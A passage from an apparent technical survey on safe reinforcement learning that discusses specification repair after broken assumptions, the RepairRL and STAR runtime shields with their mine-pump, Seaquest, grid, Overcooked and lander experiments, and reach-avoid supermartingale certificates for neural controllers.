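Their main example is again an arbiter that must not give grants while it is inactive. The original specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but then somebody deactivates it. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule against inactive grants, so the new controller ignored whether it was active. Weakening "always active" to "active infinitely often" allows the deactivation and keeps every guarantee. The same change would not be enough for the delivery robot, because a grant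 takes one step but the corridor takes two.

When several repairs keep the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the strongest assumptions that fit the observation, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues look for weak ones. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one violation is little evidence about the environment. If the designer weakens the assumptions a lot in one direction and a later violation requires weakening them in another, they may become so weak that some guarantee must be dropped.

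This argument depends on each repair starting from the last one. A designer who keeps the original specification and a record of both violations can start again and choose a repair that fits both. The environment is also more likely to break strong assumptions again, and the repair comes only after it does. That delay may be acceptable for an arbiter that misses a few grants, but it would be too late for a robot already trapped in the corridor.

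In the preprint's five case studies, the method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees, but this is not always possible. For example, a mine pump must switch on when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and its specification assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, a repair can keep only one of the rules. Georgescu and colleagues would keep the methane rule, because running the pump during a leak could cause an explosion, but they point out that the formulas do not contain this information. Neither repair is logically better, so their method returns both and leaves the decision to someone who knows the mine.

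## A shield that repairs its specification when the world breaks an assumption

A shield's guarantees no longer hold once the environment does something its model rules out. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues published RepairRL for this case in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. When an assumption fails while a learning agent is operating, RepairRL repairs the GR(1) specification and computes a new shield from it. They tested it on a mine pump and on the submarine game Seaquest.

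### The winning region as a shield

The shield allows an action if the action obeys the controller's safety rules and keeps the game in W, the winning region of the GR(1) specification. Unlike the water tank's winning region, W also excludes safe states from which the controller could not keep reaching its goals, such as the state with the permanent bus lock.

As with the water tank, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action while the environment satisfies its safety assumptions, and it blocks only actions that no correct controller could take. But the agent can stall by switching to a different winning strategy at every step and never finishing one.

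### From a broken assumption to a new shield

A checker compares each observed step with the safety assumptions. If one of them fails, RepairRL pauses the agent and starts a repair procedure based on the one that Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*. It has four steps:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the run that has just occurred.
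2. The synthesis tool Spectra checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, the procedure skips the next step.
3. If they are not, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer defeats them. This may take several rounds, each with a new counter-strategy.
4. Spectra computes the winning region of the new specification, which becomes the new shield.

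The learning program, ILASP, uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. It outputs a set of formulas, so an engineer can read exactly which assumption or guarantee has changed.

The procedure can only weaken a specification's assumptions and guarantees. The new assumptions allow every run that the old ones allowed, and every run that met the old guarantees also meets the new ones. If a disturbance passes, the loop has no step that restores the guarantees it weakened.

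The search for a repair can also fail. Buckworth and colleagues report that their algorithm found a realizable specification in almost all of their benchmark cases. Alrajeh, Benjamin and Uchitel write in *Adaptation 2.0* that the effectiveness of programs that learn specifications depends heavily on their configuration.

### Methane and high water

In temporal logic, the mine pump's two rules are

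G (highwater → X pump)

G (methane → X ¬pump)

If methane and high water occur together, violating the assumption G ¬(highwater ∧ methane), the specification requires the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the shield has no action to allow.

The simplest way to weaken the assumption is to drop it. The guarantees are then unrealizable, because the environment can raise methane and high water at the same time. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues weaken the first rule to

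G ((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

and keep the methane rule as it is, because running the pump in methane is very dangerous.

They present the repair as autonomous, with no need for a human to rewrite the specification. But the specification would also be realizable if the methane rule were weakened instead, so somebody has to decide in advance which rule matters more. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel handle this better in their later preprint by leaving the choice to the user.

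### What the repaired shield achieved

In the simulated mine, between 0 and 2 units of water flow in per step, and the pump removes 6. The water counts as high above a threshold of 10. Running the pump costs four times as much when electricity is expensive as when it is cheap. The agent is also penalized for switching the pump on or off and for every step with high water. It can save money by pumping while electricity is cheap, before the water is high.

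The agents learned with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. They trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where methane and high water never coincided, then were tested in a mine where the two could occur together. An episode counts as a success if the agent obeys both the methane rule and the weakened high-water rule throughout. The table gives averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. Rewards are negative because they are mostly penalties.

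| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change | Actions replaced after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 | – |
| Agent without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 | – |
| Agent, high-water rule only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −669 | 1% |
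| Agent, methane rule only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −814 | 40% |
| Agent, static shield with both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 | 40% |
| Agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 | 19% |

The paper's description of the set-up swaps the two single-rule shields, but its results and appendix agree with the labels used here.

When the two rules conflict, the static shield with both rules allows any action the agent proposes. The agent always obeyed the high-water rule, so in these states it ran the pump despite the methane. The adaptive shield prevented this, and the average reward was only 18 lower.

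The fixed controller for the repaired specification was just as safe as the adaptive shield, but its costs were about a third higher. It follows a single strategy that ignores electricity prices, whereas the shielded agent can pump when electricity is cheaper. This is a good reason to use the winning region as a shield instead of extracting a complete controller from it.

The agent with the adaptive shield earned 93 less reward than the unshielded agent because it had to obey the rules. But enforcing the high-water rule during training made the agents learn faster, presumably because the rule and the reward penalty both discourage high water.

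### Methane that never clears

Both mine-pump rules are safety properties, since a violation is visible one step later. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues also considered a liveness requirement, that high water always eventually clears. They expressed it in GR(1) with a flag, the same way as pending requests. The flag goes up whenever the water is high and must be down infinitely often.

This requirement is unrealizable if methane can persist while the water is high. The environment can then maintain both forever, so the methane rule keeps the pump off and the water never falls. The problem arises only after the repair drops the original assumption that rules out high water during methane. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues say that it already exists under the original assumptions, but under those, permanent methane would also mean permanently low water.

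They restore realizability by assuming that methane is infinitely often absent for two steps running:

G F (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane).

Two consecutive methane-free steps are needed because the specification also assumes that high water clears once the pump has run for two consecutive steps. If the water is high and methane is absent at steps 5 and 6, the pump may run at steps 6 and 7, since the methane rule depends only on the previous step. If methane were absent only at step 5, the pump would have to stop at step 7, and the environment could keep the water high forever by never allowing two methane-free steps in a row.

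The simulation is consistent with these assumptions. Two steps of pumping lower the water from its maximum level of 18 to 10, even when water flows in at the fastest rate. Methane appears with probability 1/6 at each clear step and disappears with probability 1/4 at each methane step, so in the long run it is absent 60% of the time. A clear step is followed by another with probability 5/6, so a two-step window without methane begins at half of all steps, and such windows recur almost surely.

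In a real mine, the checker can never refute this recurrence assumption. When no window has occurred for a long time, it can only warn the engineers, not start a repair. In the simulated mine, a methane episode lasts longer than 20 steps with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a warning after 20 steps of methane would usually mean that something had changed.

### A submarine that uses oxygen faster

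In Seaquest, the player earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues modified the game so that a full tank holds 64 units of oxygen and the submarine uses one unit per step underwater, eight times the original rate. Each move changes the depth by 4, and divers appear at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. The specification's goals are to keep rescuing divers at all four depths.

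The full specification does not forbid running out of oxygen, but under it, a submarine without oxygen cannot move and so can't rescue any more divers. Every state without oxygen is therefore outside the winning region, and the shield keeps the submarine out of those states. The safety rule follows from the liveness goals, so if a repair removed all four rescue goals, the shield would no longer need to protect the oxygen supply.

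The agents learned from the screen image with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the test, oxygen use doubled to two units per step once the tank was down to 48. The table compares five agents, averaged over five seeds. An episode is a success if the oxygen never runs out.

| Agent | Success in training | Score in training | Success after the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
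| No shield | 0.19 | 142 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Shield that ignores depth | 1.00 | 377 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Static shield | 1.00 | 224 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Shield repaired in advance | 1.00 | 262 | 1.00 | 76 |
| Adaptive shield | 1.00 | 225 | 1.00 | 59 |

The static shield lets the submarine stay down as long as it has one unit of oxygen for each move needed to reach the surface. At a depth of 92, that is about 23 units, which would get the submarine only halfway up at the doubled rate of oxygen use. The shield that ignores depth intervenes more often, but the extra interventions rarely helped.

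The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test episode. Its score was lower than with the shield repaired in advance, but the standard errors were 20 and 14 points, so the difference means little. Both agents scored far less than in training. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues suggest that faster oxygen use leaves less time to score, and that the agents may have memorized sequences of actions, since Atari games are deterministic. They think the agents might need retraining to recover their performance.

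The revised paper adds constrained policy optimization and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, two methods that limit violations during training without a shield. Both also kept the submarine in the winning region at every step, before and after the change. An agent that never left the surface would do equally well on this measure.

### Were any goals given up?

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues report that the Seaquest repair weakens only the assumption about oxygen. They say they chose the level of 48 so that the submarine could still reach every diver.

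The paper's own numbers do not support this for the deepest diver. A trip to a depth of 92 takes 46 moves, 23 each way. A full tank lasts only 40 steps, 16 until it falls to 48 units and 24 more at two units each, so the submarine would run out of oxygen on the way up. Either the simulator differs from the published description, or the repair should have weakened the goal of rescuing divers at that depth. The reported success rate would not reveal the problem, because it measures only whether the oxygen lasts.

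The loss is easier to see in the mine. Before the change, the pump always started one step after the water was high. Under the weakened rule, the water can stay high for as long as the methane lasts. The assumption about two-step windows guarantees that the methane eventually clears, but gives no deadline, and a real mine might flood first.

### When the repair comes too late

The old shield may have let the agent into a state that is losing under the new assumptions. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues conclude instead that the new winning region always contains the current state, so the agent can continue without interruption. They infer this because the new assumptions allow the observed run and any run that met the old guarantees meets the new ones, but these facts don't rule out that the current state is losing.

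Suppose the submarine is at a depth of 92 with about 23 units of oxygen left when its oxygen use doubles. The old shield allowed this state, but a safe return would now take about 46 units. A specification that protects the oxygen supply may still be realizable for a submarine that starts at the surface with a full tank, but no new shield can save this submarine. If the realizability check starts from the current state instead, it fails, and the procedure has to weaken the guarantees until they allow the submarine to run out of oxygen.

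The experiment avoids this situation because the change always comes at 48 units. A submarine that set out with a full tank is then at most about 17 moves from the surface, so it needs at most about 34 units to get back. A test in which the change could come at any moment would show how often the repair comes in time.

The pause during a repair raises a similar problem. The procedure may have to call ILASP and Spectra several times, and Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that this can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A real mine would continue to fill during the pause, and a real submarine would continue to use oxygen. Engineers could compute repairs for the most likely violations in advance, or specify a safe action for the pause, but neither helps if the system is already in a losing state.

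### What makes the agent progress

Since the shield preserves liveness without enforcing it, whether the agent can stall depends on the task.

In the mine, the safety rules are strict enough to produce progress by themselves, provided that the assumptions hold. If the water is high during a two-step methane-free window, the weakened high-water rule forces the pump to run for two consecutive steps, which clears the water whatever the agent prefers.

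In Seaquest, the agent can stay near the surface forever and never rescue the deeper divers. At every moment it could still go down and rescue them, so the shield never intervenes. The agent goes down because it gets reward for shooting enemies and rescuing divers. If shooting near the surface gave more reward, the agent could ignore the deeper divers without leaving the winning region. The scores after the change show that the agents were still playing, but not how many divers they rescued at each depth.

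The method also requires a finite model of the environment. Water levels, oxygen and depth are easy to divide into a few values, but Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues expect difficulties with systems whose motion is continuous and complicated. They suggest that signal temporal logic, which describes real-valued signals directly, could extend the method, and they leave settings with adversaries or several agents to later work. The checker is also limited to detecting changes that affect a variable in the specification. A worn bearing in the mine pump, for example, would go unnoticed until two steps of pumping failed to clear the water.

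## A shield that makes the agent reach its goal: STARs

A shield that only keeps a goal within reach does not correct an agent that could reach the goal but never goes there. Anand and colleagues designed STARs (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields) to make the agent reach the goal, and presented the design at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

A STAR works with a trained agent. It needs only the probability that the agent gives each action at the current step, not the agent's rewards or training data. It shifts these probabilities towards actions that lead to the goal, and the shift grows the longer the agent delays taking one.

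### Rules about the long run

The shield gets its rules from a strategy template, a data structure that *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* introduced for games on graphs. A template contains three kinds of rule:

- Unsafe actions, which the controller must never take. These are its moves out of the winning region.
- Co-live actions, which the controller may take any finite number of times but must eventually stop taking.
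- Live groups, which are sets of actions. If the run keeps returning to states where the group's actions are available, the controller must keep taking actions from the group.

In LTL, the three rules are G ¬e, F G ¬e and G F src(H) → G F H, where e means taking a particular action, H means taking any action in a group, and src(H) means being in a state where one of those actions is available.

In the two-state game, where the agent can wait or go, the template is a single live group that contains only "go". An agent that waits any finite number of times and then goes follows the template, because it never returns to the first state, but an agent that waits forever violates it. The template therefore describes exactly the winning strategies of this game, of which there are infinitely many.

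A list of allowed actions can't rule out endless waiting without also ruling out some finite wait. A live group can, because it restricts only what happens over infinitely many visits and doesn't forbid waiting at any particular one.

In more complicated games, templates can miss some winning strategies. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* gives an example in which the controller must visit state d again and again. From state a, it can move directly to d, or it can move to b, where the environment sends it either to d or back to a. The controller can win by trying b first and moving directly to d only if the environment sends it back to a. But if the environment always sends it to d, the controller never makes the direct move, which is the only action in the live group. A STAR built on this template would push an agent towards the direct move even though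 the agent keeps reaching d without it.

The algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal in rounds, like the reach-avoid computation, and puts the controller's moves from each round into one live group. Each live action therefore brings the run one round closer to the goal. If the controller must reach the goal repeatedly, the computation takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges, which is no worse than solving the game by the standard method.

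Anand and colleagues can compute a template for a sure guarantee, by treating random outcomes as an opponent's choices, or for an almost-sure guarantee, by keeping them random. Neither computation uses the actual probabilities, so the designer only has to know which transitions are possible.

### The update rule

Let μ(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a. For each live group, the shield counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions. For each co-live action, it counts how often the agent has taken that action in total. Two parameters control the shield: an enforcement parameter γ and a threshold θ, both greater than zero. At each step, the shield does the following:

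1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero, replaces μ(a) with μ(a) − γ · count for a co-live action, and replaces it with μ(a) + γ · count for a live one. Other actions keep their values.
2. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
3. It sets every value at or below θ to zero and rescales again.

The next action is a random draw from the resulting distribution.

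Suppose that the agent has two actions in some state, a live one with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.95, and that θ is 0.04. After n visits without the live action, its probability is

(0.05 + γn) / (1 + γn),

and the probability of the other action is 0.95 / (1 + γn). The shield forces the live action once the second number has fallen to 0.04.

| γ | Probability of the live action after 10 visits without it | Average number of visits until the agent takes it | Visits without it before the shield forces it |
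|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 0.05 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 2,275 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 4.7 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 3.0 | 46 |

The agent almost always takes the live action long before the shield has to force it. At γ = 0.1, the chance of 228 visits in a row without it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The threshold still matters, because it rules out an endless run of bad luck and so makes the guarantee sure instead of almost sure. Anand and colleagues prove that the count never exceeds

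(1/θ − 1) / γ,

or 1 if that is larger, whatever the agent's own preferences. With θ = 0.04, this gives 240 for γ = 0.1 and 48 for γ = 0.5.

The limit works like a deadline, but unlike the step counter described earlier, it restarts after each live action, so it also suits goals that the agent must reach repeatedly. The shield also keeps the count outside the game, so the game doesn't grow with the length of the deadline. However, a STAR with fixed parameters rules out strategies that wait longer than the limit, while the template for the two-state game allows every finite wait.

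A threshold θ that is too high can remove live actions. For example, if the agent gives a live action a probability of 0.03, a threshold of 0.04 removes that action until the count has raised its probability. With k actions, θ should be below 1/k, because otherwise the third step could remove all of them.

Co-live actions do the opposite and become less likely with each use. If the agent gives one a probability of 0.6 and γ is 0.1, the action becomes unavailable after at most six uses, and its count never resets to zero.

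### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem is that the shielded agent follows the template and therefore satisfies the specification from any state in the winning region, surely or almost surely depending on the template. The theorem holds for every omega-regular specification, provided that the MDP is finite, its possible transitions are known, and the agent gives every action positive probability. The last condition is needed because an agent that was certain to take an unsafe action could leave the shield with no action to choose. A deterministic agent can meet this condition if the designer adds a small amount to each probability.

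An operator may change γ while the agent is running, for instance to send a robot to its charger quickly when the battery is low. The proof assumes a fixed γ, but it still works if γ always stays above some fixed positive number. If the operator kept lowering γ just enough to keep the push constant as the count grew, the shield might never force a live action.

Even a sure guarantee can allow very long delays when the goal is several layers away. Suppose a robot has to pass through five cells in a row. In each cell, it takes the live action with probability 0.05, and the other action always sends it back to the first cell. In the long run, it visits the first cell 3.2 million times for each arrival at the goal. A STAR reduces this to about 2,200 visits with γ = 0.1 and about 240 with γ = 0.5. In the worst case with γ = 0.1, the robot could still need about 600 billion visits, because the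 limits for the five cells multiply.

The unshielded robot in this example also almost surely reaches the goal again and again. Anand and colleagues point out that this is true of any agent that gives every action a positive probability, as long as it moves in a part of the MDP where it can always get back to the goal. In such a part, an almost-sure guarantee adds nothing by itself, but a STAR also gives control over how often the agent reaches the goal.

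Anand and colleagues state that under a sure guarantee, suitable parameters can make every run visit the goal at any chosen frequency up to 1/|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. This is slightly too strong under the update rule above, because the count is zero right after a live action, so the shield adds nothing at that point. Suppose that in the two-state game, the goal leads back to the first state and the agent goes with probability 0.05. Each time the agent returns to the first state, it will usually wait for a step, however large γ is. It therefore reaches the goal about once every three steps, while a frequency of 1/|Q| would be once every two.

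### The price in reward

A shield that only blocks harmful actions can leave an agent alone as long as it behaves safely, but one that enforces progress has to interfere even with safe behaviour, which may also earn the most reward.

Anand and colleagues prove two limits on this interference. First, for any fixed length and any ε > 0, the designer can choose γ and θ so that the shield lowers the probability of each history of that length by at most ε, provided the history can still be extended to a run that meets the specification. Second, if the template contains only live groups, the designer can make the long-run average difference between the agent's original probabilities and the shielded ones as small as desired. The second result excludes templates with unsafe or co-live actions because an agent that would otherwise keep taking such an action must give it up permanently, however little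 the shield interferes elsewhere.

The shield's effect on reward depends on whether the agent discounts later rewards. If it does, the shielded agent can come within any ε of its original reward, provided that every state is in the winning region. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the operator can keep γ very low during those steps and raise it afterwards.

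If the agent maximizes its average reward over an infinite run, postponing the goal doesn't help in this way. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in one part of a building and nothing on a 20-step round trip to its goal. It earns an average of 0.8 per step if it makes the trip once every 100 steps, and 0.98 if it makes the trip once every 1,000 steps. The designer can therefore make the loss in average reward as small as they like by having the robot visit the goal less often.

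This works only if the robot can get back. If the goal lies behind a one-way door, the shield will eventually send the robot through, and its average reward will then depend only on what it can earn on the other side. A lower γ delays the loss but doesn't reduce it. For average reward, the theorem therefore requires the whole MDP to be a good end component. When the requirement is to visit a goal again and again, this means every state is in the winning region and can be reached from every other state.

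Other specifications need a further condition. In a parity game, each state has a number, and the controller wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In a good component, the controller can get from every odd-numbered state to a state with a larger even number.

If some states lie outside the winning region, Anand and colleagues suggest using a safety shield during training to keep the agent inside it. The reward theorems then apply to what the agent has learned there. The designer must therefore know this region before training, although new goals may still arrive later.

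### Grids with a distant goal

The first experiments used a robot on randomly generated square grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, with walls, a region that gives rewards and a separate goal region. The robot had learned to maximize its average reward without regard to the goal. The distance between the two regions was 10% to 20% of the grid's width in 194 of the 383 grids, and 70% to 90% in the other 189. Each test lasted 100,000 steps.

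As the theory predicts, a higher γ led to more goal visits and less reward. Both effects were stronger when the goal was far away, because each trip kept the robot away from its rewards for longer. The robot therefore needed a lower γ on grids with a distant goal to keep the same share of its original reward.

Anand and colleagues also tried adding randomness to the robot's policy, which makes it reach the goal by accident. At similar levels of reward, the robot with a STAR visited the goal much more often. Visits stayed very low however much randomness they added, because it sent the robot all over the grid, whereas the live groups sent it towards the goal. At each level of reward, they averaged only over the grids on which a method came that close to the maximum. The two averages may therefore come from different grids, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

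### Interference as a cost

A comparison with another liveness shield would have been more informative than one with added randomness. Anand and colleagues name a design from 2019 as the closest to their own, but its software was not publicly available. That design also combines a learned controller with an additional objective, but it gets there through a game with costs. One cost measures how badly the system behaves, and the other measures how often the shield changes the controller's commands. The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the shield minimizes

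λ · interference + (1 − λ) · bad behaviour,

on average over an infinite run, while the game treats the learned controller as an opponent.

Its developers tested it on simulated traffic lights. One badly trained controller got stuck on a single light setting until traffic across the whole city stopped, but with the shield the lights kept changing. In another test, the shield reduced waiting times in traffic unlike what the controller was trained on. When λ was too high, the penalty for interfering outweighed the benefit and the shield never changed a command, which happened at λ = 0.5 in the first experiment.

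With a STAR, any positive value of the parameter γ preserves the guarantee and only changes how soon and how often the agent reaches the goal. The operator can also adjust γ during a run, while λ is fixed when the designer computes the 2019 shield. That shield is optimal for its weighted cost under its traffic model, but the designer needs to estimate probabilities, such as how often cars arrive, to compute it. A STAR needs only the possible transitions, so it can't account for some routes to the goal being much more likely to succeed than others.

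### New goals, broken actuators and larger games

A designer can add a goal while the agent is running by computing a template for that goal alone and combining its rules with the existing ones. If there are no conflicts, the designer doesn't have to recompute the old template. If an action is temporarily unavailable, the shield leaves it out until it works again. For example, if a live group contains moves to two different rooms and one door jams, the agent can still move to the other room. If an action is permanently lost, the shield marks it as unsafe.

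Two templates can conflict, however. In some state, one may require the agent to keep taking an action that the other requires it to stop taking. If the agent has no suitable alternative in that state, the algorithm adds a requirement that the agent eventually stop visiting it, then recomputes the templates.

This can exclude states from which both goals are achievable. Finding all such states is hard, because combining even two parity requirements makes the problem NP-complete. In the tests reported in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, the faster method still found the complete winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

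The agent must also be in the combined winning region when the new goal is added. If it has already gone through a one-way door, it can't satisfy a new goal on the side it left. Anand and colleagues expect this to be rare for robots, which can usually drive back to any part of their workspace. It did not happen on the grids, where they added goals during the run. RepairRL has a similar problem because it may compute a new shield too late.

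The grids are small, so Anand and colleagues used the cooking game Overcooked-AI to test how the computation scales. Two agents move around a cramped kitchen, pick up ingredients and serve soup. An additional specification requires them to keep making soups that meet certain recipe conditions. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour on a machine with 32 processor cores and as much as 256 gigabytes of memory. This computation runs only once, before the agents start.

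The graphs were that large partly because Anand and colleagues listed every combination of states and actions. Grouping states that need the same treatment might shrink them considerably. The kitchen results cover computing time but not how much the shield changes what the agents cook. Anand and colleagues expect the same trade-off there as on the grids. The shield changes little if the extra recipe resembles the one the agents learned. Otherwise, γ determines how the agents divide their time between the two recipes.

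### A lander with the wrong model

In the last experiment, a simulated moon lander had to land between two flags. Its state has eight continuous variables, and nobody supplied a finite graph of its possible transitions. Anand and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere, then placed the landing pad at a random position.

To build the shield, they divided the lander's horizontal and vertical position into a 60 × 60 grid and ignored the other six variables. They assumed that each of the four actions moves the lander exactly one cell down, right, left or up. They compared the resulting STAR with a safety shield meant to keep the lander within the area and prevent it from landing off the pad.

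| Shield | Landings on the pad in 200 runs | Average steps to a successful landing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR, with a well-chosen γ | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield tripled the number of landings on the pad, but those landings took longer than the unshielded ones. It discouraged the lander from coming down in the wrong place but did not steer it to the pad. The STAR increased the number of landings on the pad much further and shortened the flights. The average flight times cover different sets of runs, since each includes only successful landings, but the difference in success rates is far too large to be due to chance.

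None of the theorems applies to this experiment, because the grid misrepresents how the lander moves. Firing a thruster changes the lander's position only by changing its velocity. A lander drifting quickly to the right keeps moving right for a while after it starts to push left, but in the model it immediately moves one cell to the left. Whether the lander can reach the pad from a given cell depends on its speed, which the model leaves out. The computed winning region may therefore contain states from which the lander is bound to miss the pad.

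The shield probably worked well because it corrects course at every step. As long as the live action usually points towards the pad, repeated pushes can make up for many wrong predictions. The agent had also learned to avoid crashes, and a moderate γ preserves much of that skill. These are reasons to try the method on complicated machines, but 13% of the runs still failed, and the success rate could be quite different in stronger wind or with another lander.

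A sure guarantee for the lander would require a finite model that includes its speed and angle and every transition the real lander can make. A grid with only 60 values for each of the eight variables would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cells, some 76 million times the number of states in the largest kitchen.

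## A neural controller certified to reach its target with a stated probability

The STAR for the moon lander had no guarantee because its finite model was wrong. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) prove guarantees for continuous, noisy systems without replacing them with a finite model. They train a neural controller together with a second network, the certificate, which a program then checks. If the check succeeds, the controller has probability at least p of reaching the target without entering the hazard, from every allowed starting state and with no time limit. By contrast, most of the learned value functions described earlier had no proof, and probabilistic shields usually assess risk over a limited number of steps.

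### The certificate

The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale. In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Here the quantity is V(x), a number that the certificate assigns to the current state x. V must be continuous and meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
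- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every hazard state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, the expected value of V after the next step is at least ε below its present value. This must hold in every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the hazard level 1/(1 − p) is 10. V may rise on a given step, as long as it falls on average.

To see why this limits the risk, we can stop each run when V reaches 10 and set V to zero when the robot reaches the target. V still never rises on average, so its average over all runs stays at or below its starting value, which is at most 1. If more than one run in ten reached level 10, those runs alone would push the average above 1, because V is never negative in the others. So the chance of reaching level 10 is at most one in ten, and the robot can't enter the hazard without reaching that level. For p = 0.99, the same argument needs a hazard level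 of 100.

Suppose a cart on a slippery track starts 1 metre from its target, and the hazard is 10 metres from the target. Each step takes the cart 1 metre closer with probability 0.6 and 1 metre further away with probability 0.4. The distance x to the target is a certificate for p = 0.9 because it is 1 at the start, is 10 at the hazard, and falls by 0.2 per step on average.

The cart's true chance of success is about 99.1%, so this certificate gives a rather loose lower bound. The function (1.4ˣ − 1)/0.4 gives a better one. It also starts at 1 and falls on average, but it reaches about 69.8 at the hazard, which proves a success probability of at least 98.6%. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats verification as a search for the certificate with the highest bound, for systems with polynomial equations of motion.

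### Why the expected fall forces arrival

A robot that never leaves its dock meets all the conditions except the last. V stays at 1 forever, which the last condition would allow if ε could be zero. The argument about level 10 would still work, so the certificate would prove safety but not progress. With ε = 0 and no target, the conditions are those of a stochastic barrier function, an older tool for proving safety.

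V is never negative, so it cannot keep falling forever when ε is above zero. If V starts at 1 and ε is 0.01, a run lasts at most 100 steps on average before the robot reaches the target or V reaches 10. In general, the limit is V(x₀)/ε, where x₀ is the starting state. The published proof omits the division by ε. A run therefore ends in one of these two ways with probability one. When V starts at 1, at most one run in ten ends with V reaching 10, and in the rest the robot reaches the target safely.

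The conditions also imply a deadline. Let h be the probability that V has reached 10 within n steps, and w the probability that the run is still going after n steps. The first group of runs contributes at least 10h to the average of V, and the second has used up an expected fall of at least εnw. Since V started at no more than 1,

10h + εnw ≤ 1.

For n = 10/ε, this gives h + w ≤ 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the robot therefore arrives safely within 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.9.

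When there is a hazard, the method cannot prove that the robot arrives safely with probability one, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1. If there is no hazard, the last condition alone proves that the robot arrives with probability one.

### A learner and a verifier

Finding a suitable V by hand is rarely possible for a neural controller, so Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues use a loop:

1. Standard reinforcement learning gives the controller a reasonable start, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the hazard.
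2. The learner trains both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a collection of states. It estimates the expected next value of V from random samples.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, the verifier adds the counterexamples it has found to the learner's collection. The grid becomes finer, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop stops when the check succeeds or time runs out. The verifier doesn't use the learner's estimates, so errors in those estimates cannot invalidate the guarantee.

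The verifier can only examine finitely many points, so it needs to know how much V can change between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the equations of motion and the controller, and suppose that every state lies within τ of a grid point. The verifier then requires the expected fall at each relevant grid point to be more than τK, where

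K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

This margin ensures that V also falls at the states in between. For example, if L_V is 5 and the other two constants are 1, K is 15. With τ = 0.001, the expected fall must exceed 0.015 at every relevant point. A square with sides of length 2 needs about 4 million points at this spacing. A system with six variables, such as the lander of Hsu and colleagues, would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ points at the same spacing.

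For the starting states and the hazard, the verifier uses interval arithmetic, which computes bounds on a network's output over a grid cell. To handle noise, it also divides the possible disturbances into cells and weights an upper bound for each cell by that cell's probability.

### What the method certified

The tests used three simulated systems, each with two state variables and random noise. Each run had a three-hour time limit. The first system was a simple linear one with limited control. The second was a pendulum that had to become nearly upright and nearly still. In the third, an agent had to reach the middle of a square while avoiding two obstacles.

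For comparison, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues also trained a certificate for arrival alone and then calculated how much safety it happened to prove.

| System | Certified probability, safety and arrival trained together | Certified probability, arrival trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none |

A certificate trained only to show that the controller reaches its target may prove little about safety, because its value can fall on the way to the target without being high at the hazard.

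In another experiment, the controllers received only a fifth of the usual preliminary training, and the method could not certify any of them unchanged. When the method could also modify the controllers, it certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds of the loop and 80.9% for collision avoidance after three, but it still failed on the pendulum. The linear system's figure is higher than in the main experiment, even though its controller started out worse, so the certified probabilities depend partly on how the search happened to go.

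The guarantee also ends on arrival, so the pendulum may fall over afterwards. And it holds only if the equations of motion and the noise distribution are correct. If the cart's chance of moving closer were 0.45 instead of 0.6, its distance from the target would rise on average, and its true chance of safe arrival would be about 79%, below the certified 90%. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with models whose probabilities depend on parameters.

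### Probabilities close to one

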